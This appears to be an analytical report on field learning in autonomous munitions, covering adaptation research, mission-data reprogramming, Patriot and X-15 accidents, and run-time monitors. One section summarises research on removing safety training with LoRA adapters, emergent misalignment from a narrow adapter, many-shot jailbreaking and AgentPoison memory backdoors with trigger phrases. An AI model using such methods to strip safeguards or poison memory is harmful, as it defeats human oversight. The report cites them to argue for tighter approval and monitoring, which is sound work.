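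In *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026) found that a basic version of the teacher-student design improved accuracy from 18.0 to 27.3 per cent on one pass through a set of damaged pictures, but averaged 7.9 per cent over 20 passes. When they froze the teacher at its original weights, the long-run figure was 31.3 per cent. Across four published methods, the adapted model finished at least one percentage point below the unchanged one in 21 of 40 long tests, and freezing the teacher cut that to three. Freezing the teacher also slowed learning, and on one test where the original design had worked well, it lowered accuracy by 17.4 points.

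Resets have limits too. *Reliability-Gated Source Anchoring for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) reports that, on the hard level with the newer network, one method scored 24.0 per cent without resets, 23.5 with fixed resets and 16.0 with Lim and colleagues' version. The paper suggests that returning to an original model that is itself failing does harm, but this can't be the whole explanation, because the same resets helped an older network whose original was even worse. The original model also fails in the tyre problem, so a reset munition goes back to missing covered tanks.

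These tests used damaged photographs, so they cannot show how soon a weapon would decline. A munition that took one picture a second would need about three and a half hours to collect 12,500 pictures. If it flew for an hour and returned to its original weights on landing, it might get the early benefit and avoid the later decline. A submarine on a 60-day patrol could not rely on this. A munition might also have to train on small batches, which gave worse results in Sójka and colleagues' tests. The adapted models fell at least a point below the original in 13 of 20 cases with batches of 10 pictures, compared with 8 of 20 with batches of 64.

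High average accuracy can also hide new mistakes. Sójka and colleagues counted the pictures that the original model labelled correctly and the adapted model got wrong. With the CoTTA method, that number kept rising with each pass, even on tests where CoTTA had the highest overall accuracy of any method. A munition could get better at recognising vehicles overall but begin to strike buses that the approved version would have left alone.

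### What an enemy can teach a weapon

An enemy controls part of what a munition photographs. A deception can mislead a fixed classifier only in the pictures where it appears, but if the classifier learns in the field, the deception can also change its weights and so affect how the munition treats other things later.

Su, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, measured how much manipulated pictures could harm a model's performance on unmanipulated ones. With the simplest adaptation method, the error rate rose from 19.7 per cent to as much as 73.9 per cent. With a method that had several safeguards, it rose from 16.4 per cent to between 17 and 19 per cent.

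The model that did not adapt had an error rate of 43.8 per cent on the same degraded pictures. Even under attack, the safeguarded method made less than half as many mistakes as that model, while the simplest method made far more. Su and colleagues also added protections to a basic method one by one. Filtering out uncertain pictures cut its worst error rate from 73.9 to 46.2 per cent, and also using altered copies of each picture cut it to 24.0 per cent. They concluded that earlier work had probably overstated the risk.

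That supports adaptation, but it concerns average error. An enemy might care about only one kind of object, and the error for that object could change a lot while the average changes little. A state with months to prepare might also do better than the researchers did. A laboratory that retrains on pictures from the front is also exposed to manipulation, since the enemy has influenced those pictures, but it can compare reports from many units and test the result on pictures the enemy never touched.

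### Five hundred different weapons

Munitions that learn separately become less alike, and *RDumb* gives an idea of how much. One method averaged 22.2 per cent accuracy over nine runs on the easy level, with a spread of plus or minus 18.4 points. All the runs had the same starting weights and training program, and differed only in the speed and order of the damage. With regular resets the spread was 0.9 points, so resets keep units more alike as well as limiting their decline.

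A commander who has seen one fixed munition perform badly in snow can expect the same from the other 499. If each munition learns separately, that experience is a much weaker guide to how the next one will perform. If the army tests 25 munitions chosen at random and finds nothing wrong, it still cannot rule out, at the usual 95 per cent confidence, that about 55 of the 500 have a serious fault. *Armaments Center Analysis of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Impacts* (Schumeg, 2022), a US Army presentation, lists uncertainty in continuous learning among the challenges to fielding AI, alongside configuration management, which means tracking which version is where.

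Learning in the field also makes a mistaken strike harder to investigate. Suppose a munition hits a bus. If its software was fixed, investigators can show similar pictures to another munition with the same software and see whether it makes the same mistake. If the munition was on its twelfth night of learning, the version that fired may have existed only on that munition and been destroyed in the explosion. Investigators could not then establish whether the fault was in the approved classifier or came from later training, which also makes it harder to decide who should answer for the strike.

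Saving copies would help and would take little storage. At 32 bits each, 25 million weights take up 100 megabytes, so copies from all 500 munitions would total 50 gigabytes a night. But a copy made before take-off doesn't include what the munition learned in flight. To rebuild the final version, investigators would also need the pictures it trained on, in the right order, and those were probably on board too.

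Pooling the munitions' adjustments would remove most of the divergence, but it would also spread one munition's mistakes, or an enemy's manipulation, across the fleet. With central retraining, a fault the laboratory misses also reaches all 500 munitions on the same day, whereas without pooling, a fault that one munition learns in the field stays in that munition. But the laboratory can test the new version before anyone flies it, and can withdraw a known file if the tests missed something.

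### Learning only between missions

The army could also let each munition collect pictures in flight but train only at the depot, keeping its model's weights fixed from take-off to landing. Technicians could label some of the pictures, add old ones for replay, check the result and save a copy, so investigators would know exactly which version had fired. The model could not get worse unnoticed during a flight, and forgetting and manipulation would be easier to catch.

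If each munition learned separately at the depot, the army would still have 500 versions to check, and most pictures would still lack reliable labels. The army would also lose the one clear advantage of on-platform learning, which is that a munition can adapt during a mission. A munition at the depot could instead receive a centrally retrained classifier, so separate learning there makes sense mainly if the depot has lost contact with the laboratory, or if units face such different conditions that a shared version would serve them badly.

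That leaves weapons such as the submarine, which cannot return or receive a large update. If it has to learn alone, the experiments support keeping the original weights on board, replaying labelled recordings of ships it already knows, and resetting when its answers start to concentrate on a few categories. These measures limit how badly it can go wrong, but they do not supply the missing label for the new sound. If the submarine first guesses that the enemy warship is a freighter, training on that guess will make the error harder to correct.

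## Can the weights stay frozen while other settings change?

Most of the problems with learning in the field come from changing the weights without reliable labels. An army can avoid these problems by leaving the program and weights as approved and using a separate settings file for anything it may need to change quickly. Air forces already update jammers and radar warning equipment this way. A hash check can still confirm that the program and weights are the approved ones, but a new setting can alter what a weapon attacks as much as new weights can.

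For the 500 munitions, senior officials would approve the program, the weights and a permitted range for each setting. If engineers write the ranges into the program, its hash will also reveal any change to them. The values here are invented.

| Setting | Value today | Approved range |
|---|---|---|
| Score needed to strike | 0.80 | 0.75 to 0.95 |
| Labels that permit a strike | Tank | Tank only |
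| Height while searching | 200 metres | 100 to 500 metres |

To change a setting, an officer signs a new file and technicians load it. The program compares each value with its range and rejects the file if any value falls outside it.

When the enemy puts tyres on its tanks, the army can lower the threshold to 0.75 the same day, but a tank covered in tyres scores only 0.55, which is still below the threshold. Officials could instead approve a range that goes down to 0.50. That would make the weapon more adaptable, but officials would be accepting more risk in advance.

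### Threat libraries and mission data

Israel's Harpy drone is a simple case. According to CSIS, it can circle for up to nine hours, searching for emissions that match an onboard library of enemy radars, then home in on the source and attack it.

Suppose one entry in such a library covers radars that transmit between 3.00 and 3.10 gigahertz. If the enemy retunes its radar to 2.95, the drone ignores it until somebody widens the entry. An analyst in a hurry might extend it down to 2.70, which would include frequencies that airport and weather radars use. A real system would also compare features such as pulse timing, but the analyst's edit could still add civilian targets without changing the program.

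The US Air Force separates programs from data in a similar way. An aircraft's jammer or warning receiver has a main program, called the operational flight program, and a mission data file, which lists known threats and countermeasures. The Department of the Air Force's *Electromagnetic Warfare Integrated Reprogramming* (2021), a manual that was still in force in March 2026, when the Department of the Air Force issued a unit's supplement to it, sets out how a change reaches an aircraft:

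1. Analysts compare new intelligence with existing data and flag radars that seem to have changed. Aircrews can also report faults.
2. A reprogramming centre works out how the change affects each type of equipment. It may recommend new tactics instead of new data.
3. If new data is the answer, the centre writes it and tests it in a laboratory, by simulation or by analysis. It arranges a flight test only if the change requires one.
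4. The command responsible for the aircraft authorises units to load the file, and a commander decides whether to do so.
5. Units report back within 72 hours of loading it.

The data and the program mostly come from different people. A group at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida produces mission data for combat aircraft; AFA's *Warfighters in Action* (2023) identifies it as today's 350th Spectrum Warfare Group. An office at Robins Air Force Base in Georgia writes most of the flight programs. Countries that fly the same aircraft may also want different data. Jennings (2023) reports that Australia, Canada and Britain share a laboratory that develops and validates their own mission data for the F-35 fighter.

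Under the Air Force manual, changing only the mission data does not count as modifying the aircraft, so nobody has to file a modification proposal. In an emergency, units receive new data before anyone has tested whether it works with the equipment that loads it, whereas a new flight program always needs that test. This lighter treatment makes sense for a warning receiver, but on a weapon like the Harpy, the same kind of edit would add a target. If an American service owned such a weapon, the edit might need a new senior review under Directive 3000.09, because the U.S. Department of Defense lists intended target sets among the features that can trigger a review.

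### How fast the files change

The manual sets a goal of 24 hours for emergency changes and 72 hours for urgent ones. Both periods start only after somebody validates the need for a change, so they exclude the time needed to notice and understand a new signal.

In 2023 Colonel Josh Koslov, then commander of the wing that does the updates, told Breaking Defense that the Air Force used to update F-15s and B-52s every three months. Koslov wanted to do it in three hours. By June 2024 more than half of the wing's 70 electronic warfare systems had reached that mark, according to C4ISRNET's *US Air Force says it's on verge of rapid electronic warfare updates* (2024). This is hard to reconcile with what Vedula and colleagues found only a year earlier, that an urgent update for one threat could take weeks or months. The wing may have improved quickly, or the two figures may cover different parts of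 the process.

Larger files still seem to take days. *NAWCWD Team Delivers F-35 MDF in Record Time* (Smith, 2024) describes how a Navy team and its Air Force partners halved the usual time to produce an F-35 file with more than 100 intelligence changes, saving days. According to Breaking Defense's *As EW proliferates, Air Force Spectrum Warfare Wing speeds organic waveform development* (2025), Koslov's successor said the wing had in some cases halved the time for reprogramming waveforms. Delivery can be very fast. Tinker Air Force Base's *AWACS demonstrates historic firsts, receives and processes in-air EW updates in minutes* describes a test in which a radar aircraft received and processed new data in flight.

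Testing is a weaker point. In fiscal 2020 DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, found that the American laboratory for F-35 mission data lacked the equipment to test files under realistic conditions. Programme managers had also cut funding for flight tests of new files. Aronson's *Breathing AIR into MDF reprogramming* describes a risk matrix that the Air Force has tried out for wartime use, which lets a squadron shorten its technical review and tell commanders how much risk they are accepting. That trade-off is reasonable when the likely victim of a bad file is the aircraft carrying it, but when the file chooses targets, much of the risk falls on people who had no part in the decision.

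### What a threshold can do

Suppose the munitions search an area that contains 50 tanks and 950 civilian vehicles. At a threshold of 0.80, the classifier detects 80 per cent of the tanks and mistakes 1 per cent of the civilian vehicles for tanks. At 0.50, it detects 95 per cent of the tanks, including many under tyres, but mistakes 5 per cent of the civilian vehicles for tanks.

| Threshold | Tanks detected | Civilian vehicles taken for tanks | Share of detections that are tanks |
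|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 50 × 0.80 = 40 | 950 × 0.01 = 9.5 | 81% |
| 0.50 | 50 × 0.95 = 47.5 | 950 × 0.05 = 47.5 | 50% |

With the lower threshold, the system finds 7.5 more tanks but also picks out 38 more civilian vehicles, about five for each extra tank. All 25 million weights are the same in both rows. Few of the weight changes an army would knowingly accept could do as much harm as this change in threshold.

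A threshold that works in one place can also be wrong in another. If the area held five tanks and 995 civilian vehicles, the original setting of 0.80 would produce four correct detections and about ten false ones. Approving a range of thresholds therefore does little to prevent errors unless the approval also limits where the army may use the weapon.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three aircrew. Patriot's software did not learn in the field. The inquiries found several causes, including the criteria for classifying threats and the mode in which crews operated the system.

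A battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado on 22 March after classifying it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. The classification criteria were very broad because engineers had based them on anti-radiation missiles from around the world, and the Tornado's descent fitted them. The board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. The battery also lacked one set of the codes that coalition aircraft used to identify themselves. Its crew had about a minute to decide, and if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

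The criteria were one of eight contributory factors. Another was a fault in the Tornado's identification transponder. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command's inquiry attributed the misidentification to that fault and found that the crew that fired had followed their procedures. Both accounts can be right, because a working transponder would have saved the aircraft, and tighter criteria might have saved it without one.

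The second case, in April, involved two settings that were dangerous only together. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes it from inside the Army, where Hawley had studied Patriot crews for decades. After the Tornado was lost, commanders left batteries in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby so that someone could take a second look before firing. Radar interference then produced a false track of a ballistic missile. An officer at the battalion command post ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them.

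| | Launchers on standby | Launchers ready |
|---|---|---|
| **Semi-automatic mode** | No launch | Launch only if an operator authorises it |
| **Automatic mode** | No launch | Launch unless an operator stops it |

The order moved the battery from the bottom left of the table to the bottom right, and the battery fired. With no ballistic missile to hit, the interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F/A-18. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports Central Command's conclusion that operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile. Hawley's account explains why their equipment showed them a missile.

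The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's largely automatic protocol suited to a heavy missile attack but a poor match for the war in Iraq. Patriot units there engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With 60 batteries watching, friendly aircraft could have been observed millions of times, so even one error in a million observations might have caused a shootdown. The board recommended more control by operators. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports that an Army briefing that year had already advised crews to run the system manually.

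### Adapters

An adapter is a small set of extra numbers that engineers train beside frozen weights. Hu and colleagues at Microsoft introduced the most common kind in *LoRA* (2021). Large models do much of their work by multiplying a list of numbers, *x*, by a matrix of weights, *W*. The adapter adds a second path through two thin matrices, *A* and *B*:

output = *Wx* + *B*(*Ax*)

If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16,777,216 weights. In an adapter of rank 8, *A* maps the 4,096 inputs to eight numbers and *B* maps those eight to 4,096 outputs. *A* and *B* together hold 2 × 8 × 4,096 = 65,536 numbers, about 0.4 per cent as many as *W*.

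This makes updates much easier to send. At 300 bits a second, the submarine that needed about a month to receive a full set of weights could receive one such adapter in about two hours. An army could also store several adapters on a weapon, perhaps one for snow and one for desert, and choose between them in the settings file.

But a small file can have a large effect. Adding the adapter is equivalent to replacing the original matrix with *W* + *BA*, in which all 16.8 million weights may differ from the originals. Although the adapter cannot change them all independently, it can make the matrix give any output for each of eight independent inputs the trainer chooses. Engineers usually attach adapters to many of a model's matrices.

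Experiments on language models show that training an adapter can change behaviour a great deal while the original weights stay frozen. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023), Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish used adapters to remove the safety training of a 70-billion-weight model for less than $200. The model then refused only about 1 per cent of harmful requests on two tests and kept its general abilities. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues trained a single adapter of rank 1 on narrowly harmful text, such as bad medical advice, and the model began to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects.

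In *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), the company Thinking Machines Lab found that adapters matched full retraining on small and medium-sized sets of examples but fell behind when there was more to learn than the adapter could hold. An adapter could probably hold what an army needed to teach a classifier about tyres, and it could probably also hold harmful behaviour that an enemy wanted to add.

Adding an adapter to a weapon is therefore almost the same as changing its weights, even if the base weights stay frozen. An engineer can add *BA* to *W* and store the result as one file, and the weapon will behave as it did with the adapter in a separate file, apart from rounding. The hash of the weights matches the approved record only if the adapter is kept separate. Since the behaviour is the same either way, the approval should treat both cases alike, which means testing each adapter together with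 the base model as a new version. A weapon that trains its own adapter in flight is learning on the platform, which brings all the problems of labels, forgetting and manipulation.

### Instructions and memory

If a system is built on a language model, its behaviour can change through its standing instructions and mission orders as well as its stored notes. Suppose such a system assigns targets to munitions, and an officer tells it to "treat any vehicle covered in tyres as a tank". Its assignments may change at once and may include farm trailers loaded with tyres.

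In some respects this resembles training. Von Oswald and colleagues proved in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2023) that, for simple regression problems, a simplified version of a language model's layer can perform the equivalent of a training step on examples in its input. This does not establish that full-sized models work that way. The practical effect is clearer. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), Anil and colleagues filled models' inputs with up to hundreds of invented dialogues in which an assistant answered harmful questions. Several leading models of the time then answered such questions too, and more examples made this more likely.

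Stored notes carry an extra risk because a bad one can stay in use for many missions. In *AgentPoison* (2024), Chen, Xiang and colleagues planted false entries in the memories of three systems, one of which controlled a simulated car. These made up less than 0.1 per cent of each memory. When a trigger phrase appeared, the systems usually retrieved the false entries and often acted on them. Without the phrase, performance hardly changed, so a tester who did not know it would probably have found nothing wrong.

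An army could hash the standing instructions along with the weights and let officers fill in only certain blanks, such as a map reference or a vehicle type from a list. It could also erase the system's notes after each mission, which would remove any planted entries but also anything useful the system had recorded. If the army wants to keep the notes, someone has to review them before the next mission, as they would any other change to the settings.

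### What the approval has to cover

Officials who approve a base version with adjustable settings are approving every weapon that those settings can produce. The munition's threshold can be set from 0.75 to 0.95 in steps of 0.01, which gives 21 possible values. The search height can be set from 100 to 500 metres in steps of 50, which gives nine values and 189 combinations of the two settings. If the army can also choose among five adapters, there are 945 combinations. A library of ten enemy tank models, each of which a commander can switch on or off, multiplies the total by 1,024, to 967,680. Simulating each combination for an hour would take one computer about 110 years.

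Testers can sometimes avoid most of this work by testing only the ends of a range. This works for the threshold because any picture that scores above 0.95 also scores above 0.75. On a given set of pictures, raising the threshold can only reduce false alarms and increase missed tanks. If the false alarms are acceptable at 0.75 and the misses are acceptable at 0.95, both are acceptable at every value in between.

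The error rate may not rise or fall steadily with height. Suppose the classifier mistakes 1 per cent of buses for tanks from 100 metres and 0.5 per cent from 500 metres, where the image shows little detail. From 300 metres, where a bus roof has about the proportions of a tank, it mistakes 6 per cent. Tests at only 100 and 500 metres would miss this. Tests at heights in between would find it, provided the error rate varies smoothly. If engineers could show that the rate never changes by more than 0.04 percentage points per metre, then with tests every 50 metres, the rate at an untested height could be at most one percentage point above the average of the two nearest results. That is difficult to show for a classifier with 25 million weights, because small changes in a picture sometimes cause large changes in the score.

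Settings can also interact, as they did in the Patriot battery. A tester who started from semi-automatic mode with launchers on standby, and changed one setting at a time, would never have seen a launch that no operator had authorised. Testing all four combinations of the two settings would have revealed it. Ten settings with two values each have 1,024 combinations, which can all be tested in a simulator but not on a firing range.

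Adapters and written instructions have no useful extremes to test. Testers have no reason to expect an adapter halfway between the ones for snow and desert to work well in mud, and two sentences that mean the same to an officer may produce different results. Sclar and colleagues, in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023), changed only the formatting of a prompt, such as its spacing and punctuation, and saw one model's accuracy vary by as much as 76 percentage points. Newer models are probably less sensitive to formatting, but testers would have to establish that for the model in the weapon.

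The record that officials sign should therefore contain the hash of the base version, the range of each numerical setting, any forbidden combinations, and the hash of each adapter and set of instructions that testers have tried with that base. An army can keep this manageable by allowing few settings and narrow ranges, but it then has fewer ways to respond to the enemy. If every threshold low enough to detect tanks covered with tyres also causes munitions to attack buses, no setting will solve the problem, and the army has to change the weights or use another weapon.

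## Can learning be confined within an approved envelope?

Suppose the army decides that the munitions must be able to change their own weights. Officials cannot approve the resulting classifiers in advance, because those classifiers do not exist yet. Officials could instead approve an adaptation envelope, a set of limits on how a weapon may change itself. The hash check would then cover the part of the software that enforces the limits, and that part would stay fixed.

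Engineers can confine learning by limiting how much the model's weights change, how far its answers differ from the approved model's, or what the weapon does. Limits on behaviour have the longest track record, mainly in aircraft. Instruments there can measure the danger directly, but no instrument measures whether an object is civilian.

### A limit on the weights

Engineers usually measure the distance between two sets of weights by squaring every difference, adding the squares and taking the square root. This kind of envelope keeps the distance from the approved weights below a chosen number, ε. To turn that into a promise about behaviour, engineers need a second number, L, such that no output score can move by more than L times the distance. (These are the classifier's raw scores, before it converts them to the scale from 0 to 1.)

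At worst, learning lowers the leading score by Lε and raises the runner-up by the same amount, so the decision cannot change if the lead is more than 2Lε. With L = 50 and ε = 0.01, the lead must exceed 2 × 50 × 0.01 = 1.0. If a picture has raw scores of 4.1 for "bus" and 2.6 for "tank", no permitted learning can put "tank" ahead. If the scores are 4.1 and 3.3, learning could change the decision, because "bus" might fall to 3.6 while "tank" rises to 3.8.

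The guarantee holds whatever the munition trains on, including pictures an enemy has arranged. This is an advantage over safeguards that only make bad learning less likely.

But a distance limit of 0.01 allows only very small changes. If all 25 million weights moved equally, each could move by only 0.000002. The single training step worked through earlier moved one weight by 0.0002. If every weight moved that far, the distance would be 1.0, a hundred times the limit.

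It is also hard to find a useful value of L. A change in an early layer of a network passes through all the later layers, and each may enlarge it. If engineers can show only that each of 20 layers enlarges a change by no more than a factor of three, they have to set L at 3 to the power of 20, or about 3.5 billion. The true effect is probably far smaller, because no real picture is likely to trigger the worst case in every layer, but engineers cannot guarantee that without proof. With L at 3.5 billion, keeping every score within 0.5 of its approved value would require an ε of about 0.00000000014. A change that small cannot be recorded in a weight of about 0.5 stored as a 32-bit number. *Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks* (2026) sets out a bound of this form and describes it as one that "can be conservative".

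Even a perfect value of L would not solve the tyre problem. In the simplified classifier that chooses only between "tank" and "not a tank", the one raw score is the log-odds. A covered tank scores 0.55, which is a log-odds of 0.20, and the strike threshold of 0.80 is a log-odds of 1.39. For the covered tank to reach the threshold, the envelope must let the raw score rise by 1.19. That allowance applies to every picture, not only pictures of tanks, so a heap of tyres or a bus that scores 0.55 could reach the threshold too.

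### A certified range for each weight

A more flexible approach gives each weight its own permitted range. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that widens these ranges while calculating the worst accuracy that any combination of weights inside them could produce on a set of labelled examples. Engineers keep ranges whose worst-case accuracy meets their requirement. If later training pushes a weight outside its range, the program moves it back to the nearest end. This last step is simple enough for a munition to carry out in flight.

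The ranges protected old abilities but often left little room for new ones. In one experiment, a small network learned to recognise handwritten digits one pair at a time. With plain ranges, its average accuracy on the second pair was 0.20. It reached 0.39 when the researchers froze the few weights that mattered most for the first pair, and 0.73 when they used examples of the second pair to decide which weights needed room. The best result depended on having examples of the new task in advance, and an army that already had pictures of tanks covered in tyres could train on them in a laboratory instead of in the field.

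This approach is harder to use with larger networks because the calculated worst-case bound gets looser as a network gets deeper. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues warn that the early layers can end up effectively frozen, and in an experiment with colour photographs they updated only the final layer. Repeated learning also leaves less room for further change, because a model that must preserve several earlier abilities has to stay inside all their ranges at once.

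The guarantee applies to average accuracy on pictures like those in the test set. With 1,000 test pictures and 95 per cent confidence, one of the paper's formulas requires a safety margin of about 3.9 percentage points. The guarantee does not cover objects missing from the test set, such as cars with mattresses on their roofs.

### A limit on disagreement

Engineers could compare the learned classifier's answers with the approved one's instead of measuring the weights. The munition would carry both classifiers, run them on the same pictures and discard the learned version if the two disagreed too often.

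A single limit on how often the retrained classifier may disagree with the approved one can reject good learning and accept bad learning. Suppose a munition passes 950 civilian vehicles and 50 tanks covered with tyres, and the approved classifier misses all the tanks. The table compares two invented results of a night's training.

| Result of training | Decisions that differ from the approved version | What the munition now does |
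|---|---|---|
| Useful | 45 of 1,000 (4.5%) | Strikes 45 covered tanks |
| Harmful | 19 of 1,000 (1.9%) | Strikes 19 more civilian vehicles |

A limit of 2 per cent would reject the useful version and accept the harmful one. The army wanted the munition to classify covered tanks differently from the approved classifier, but a simple count of disagreements includes those differences as faults.

The army could count new strikes separately for each kind of object, using stored pictures with known labels. The rule might allow any number of new strikes on pictures of tanks but none on 5,000 pictures of civilian vehicles. This would reject the harmful version if its mistakes involved vehicles like those in the pictures. It would be a much weaker check on vehicles that looked different, and the munition is learning because things at the front have begun to look different.

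### A run-time monitor and a fallback

The third option lets the learned software keep changing but puts a fixed component between it and the controls. The classic version, called the Simplex architecture, combines a high-performance controller that nobody has fully verified with a simpler, verified one that takes over when the system approaches a safety limit. This design could be used to keep a munition inside the area marked on the map.

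1. The learned software proposes a move, such as flying on to the north.
2. A run-time monitor reads the munition's position, speed and direction and calculates where the move would take it.
3. The monitor then calculates whether the fallback could still keep the munition inside the area after that move.
4. If it could, a switch passes the command on unchanged. If not, the switch gives control to the fallback, a simple program that turns the munition round.
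5. Once the munition is well inside the area again, the switch may return control to the learned software. Cautious designers might leave the fallback in charge for the rest of the flight.

The monitor has to act before the munition breaks the rule. Suppose the munition flies at 40 metres a second and its tightest turn has a radius of 160 metres. If it heads straight for the boundary, it must start turning at least 160 metres away. A monitor that checks once a second must allow another 40 metres, so it has to step in at 200 metres. On that course, a munition 100 metres inside the boundary has not yet broken the rule but can no longer avoid crossing. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, make the same distinction with a car travelling at 100 miles an hour two feet from a wall.

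Hobbs and colleagues also explain that the monitor does not depend on how the main controller works, so engineers need not repeat the safety verification when that controller changes. An army could hash the monitor, the switch and the fallback to detect any changes to them, and let the rest of the software learn. Hobbs and colleagues caution that a monitor is meant to add confidence, and that engineers still need some confidence in the main controller itself.

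The US Air Force's F-16s carry a system of this kind, which prevents crashes into the ground. In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The same system would have worked if the main controller had been a neural network instead of a person. The X-62A also relied on an independent safety system.

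In 2018, the US Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Integrated Roadmap FY2017-2042* said that the most demanding adaptive systems would need a new approach to testing, and recommended a run-time design that keeps them to "allowable, predictable, and recoverable behaviors". ASTM International, a standards organisation, first published a standard practice for such designs, F3269, for drones in 2017 and extended it to aircraft generally in 2021. The standard covers flight but not the choice of targets.

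### The X-15 accident

Adaptive controllers were flying long before modern machine learning. The third of NASA's X-15 rocket planes had one called the MH-96. It adjusted its gains, the numbers that set how strongly the control surfaces respond to an error. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, by Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, explains that the MH-96 kept raising the gains until it detected the beginnings of an oscillation, then lowered them. Pilots generally rated the third X-15 at least as highly as the other two, which had fixed gains, especially during re-entry, when flight conditions changed fastest.

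On 15 November 1967 the aircraft broke up and killed its pilot, Major Michael Adams. Barshi, Statler and Orr give the sequence in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. A minute after launch, an experiment that nobody had tested for the flight environment began arcing and disturbed the aircraft's electrical system. The aircraft slowly turned away from its heading, and at 10:34:01 Adams reported a spin. The aircraft came out of the spin 29 seconds later in an inverted dive. At 10:34:37 the adaptive system began to oscillate, driving the control surfaces back and forth to their limits. The aircraft started to break up 17 seconds later.

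Barshi and colleagues conclude that the electrical fault set off the accident and that the oscillations destroyed the aircraft. The MH-96 had a known tendency to oscillate when its gains were near their maximum. Adams had to remember to switch it off when he changed to manual control with the other stick, and he evidently forgot under a very heavy workload. Using this fallback would probably have prevented the oscillations.

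Dydek and colleagues give the adaptive controller a larger part in the accident. They simulated the electrical fault as an 80 per cent loss of effectiveness in one control surface, and found that the MH-96 could not handle the fault while a modern adaptive design could. A simulation cannot support their conclusion that the modern design would have flown all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights safely, particularly since their simulated aircraft never recovered from the spin and the real one did. A later NASA review, Dennehy, Orr and colleagues' *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (2014), calls it the only aerospace flight accident to have killed crew on a vehicle with adaptive flight control. NASA has not given up on adaptive control. The planned controls for its Space Launch System rocket borrow from the X-15's, according to NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a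 Platform for Knowledge*.

### NASA's learning F-15

In 2006 NASA flew a modified F-15 with neural networks that changed their weights in flight, to test whether the networks could help a pilot control a damaged aircraft. To limit the networks, the engineers capped the size of their weights, made them ignore small errors, and added monitors that could return the aircraft to its conventional controls.

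*Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, by Larson, Burken and colleagues, describes a simulated fault in which the network commanded a sudden, sustained pitch upwards. The first monitor cut the network off at 6 g, but this was too late, and the aircraft's momentum carried it to about 10.5 g. In a similar fault in roll, the monitor never tripped because the quantity it measured stayed below its limit.

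The team then built a "floating limiter", which monitored the network's commands instead of waiting for the aircraft to respond. It allowed any command inside a window that moved slowly to follow the network. If the commands reached the edge of the window, the limiter slowed them and stopped the network's learning. If this lasted more than 0.10 seconds in pitch or 0.25 seconds in roll, the aircraft went back to its conventional controls. With the pitch fault, the peak fell to about 2.3 g.

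In flight tests, the limiter worked better than the learning. Bomben, Smolka and colleagues report in *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System* that the limiter did not trip needlessly in normal flying, though it disengaged the network a few times when pilots flew aggressively. The networks did no harm when the aircraft was working properly, but the results were mixed when engineers simulated damage. Two pilots rated the handling on a scale from 1, the best, to 10. With one tail surface frozen in its normal position, learning improved one pilot's rating for getting a target into the gunsight from 5 to 3. With the surface frozen two degrees from that position, the other pilot's rating for the same task in pitch worsened from 2 to 5. Learning with a frozen tail surface also made the aircraft more prone to oscillations in pitch, in which the pilot's corrections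 and the aircraft's movements fall out of step and make each other worse.

The networks needed so much tuning beforehand that Bomben and colleagues said it "contradicts the promise of robustness for the unforeseen failure". The team had also hoped to carry a model of the stresses on the airframe as another monitor, but the flight computer did not have enough memory, and they later concluded that the model would not have been accurate enough anyway. They kept the aircraft to manoeuvres they had predicted to be safe.

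The F-15 had two advantages that a munition choosing targets lacks. Its networks continuously received a measured error, the difference between the aircraft's intended and actual rotation. Its monitors checked quantities that a computer can read directly, such as acceleration and the rate of change of a command.

### What a monitor can check about a target

Some limits on an attack are as easy to check as an aircraft's altitude.

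| Limit | What a simple monitor compares | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Area | The munition's position with the map | The enemy jams or fakes navigation signals |
| Time | The clock with the approved hours | The clock is wrong |
| Class of target | The classifier's label with the approved list | The label is wrong |
| No civilian objects | Nothing that a simple instrument measures | The monitor has to recognise the object |

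A monitor with these rules can block a strike outside the marked area, after the approved hours, or on anything the munition's classifier labels "truck", but it cannot block a strike on a bus that the classifier has learned to label "tank". Safety filters for driverless cars have a similar gap. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that existing filters mainly keep the vehicle itself safe, for instance by preventing collisions, and do not check whether a high-level command makes sense for the mission.

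If the army used the approved classifier as the monitor, it would block the strikes that the learning was meant to allow, because that classifier gives a covered tank a score of 0.55. If the army had a classifier that reliably told covered tanks from buses, it could use that one to choose targets, and the munition would not need to learn.

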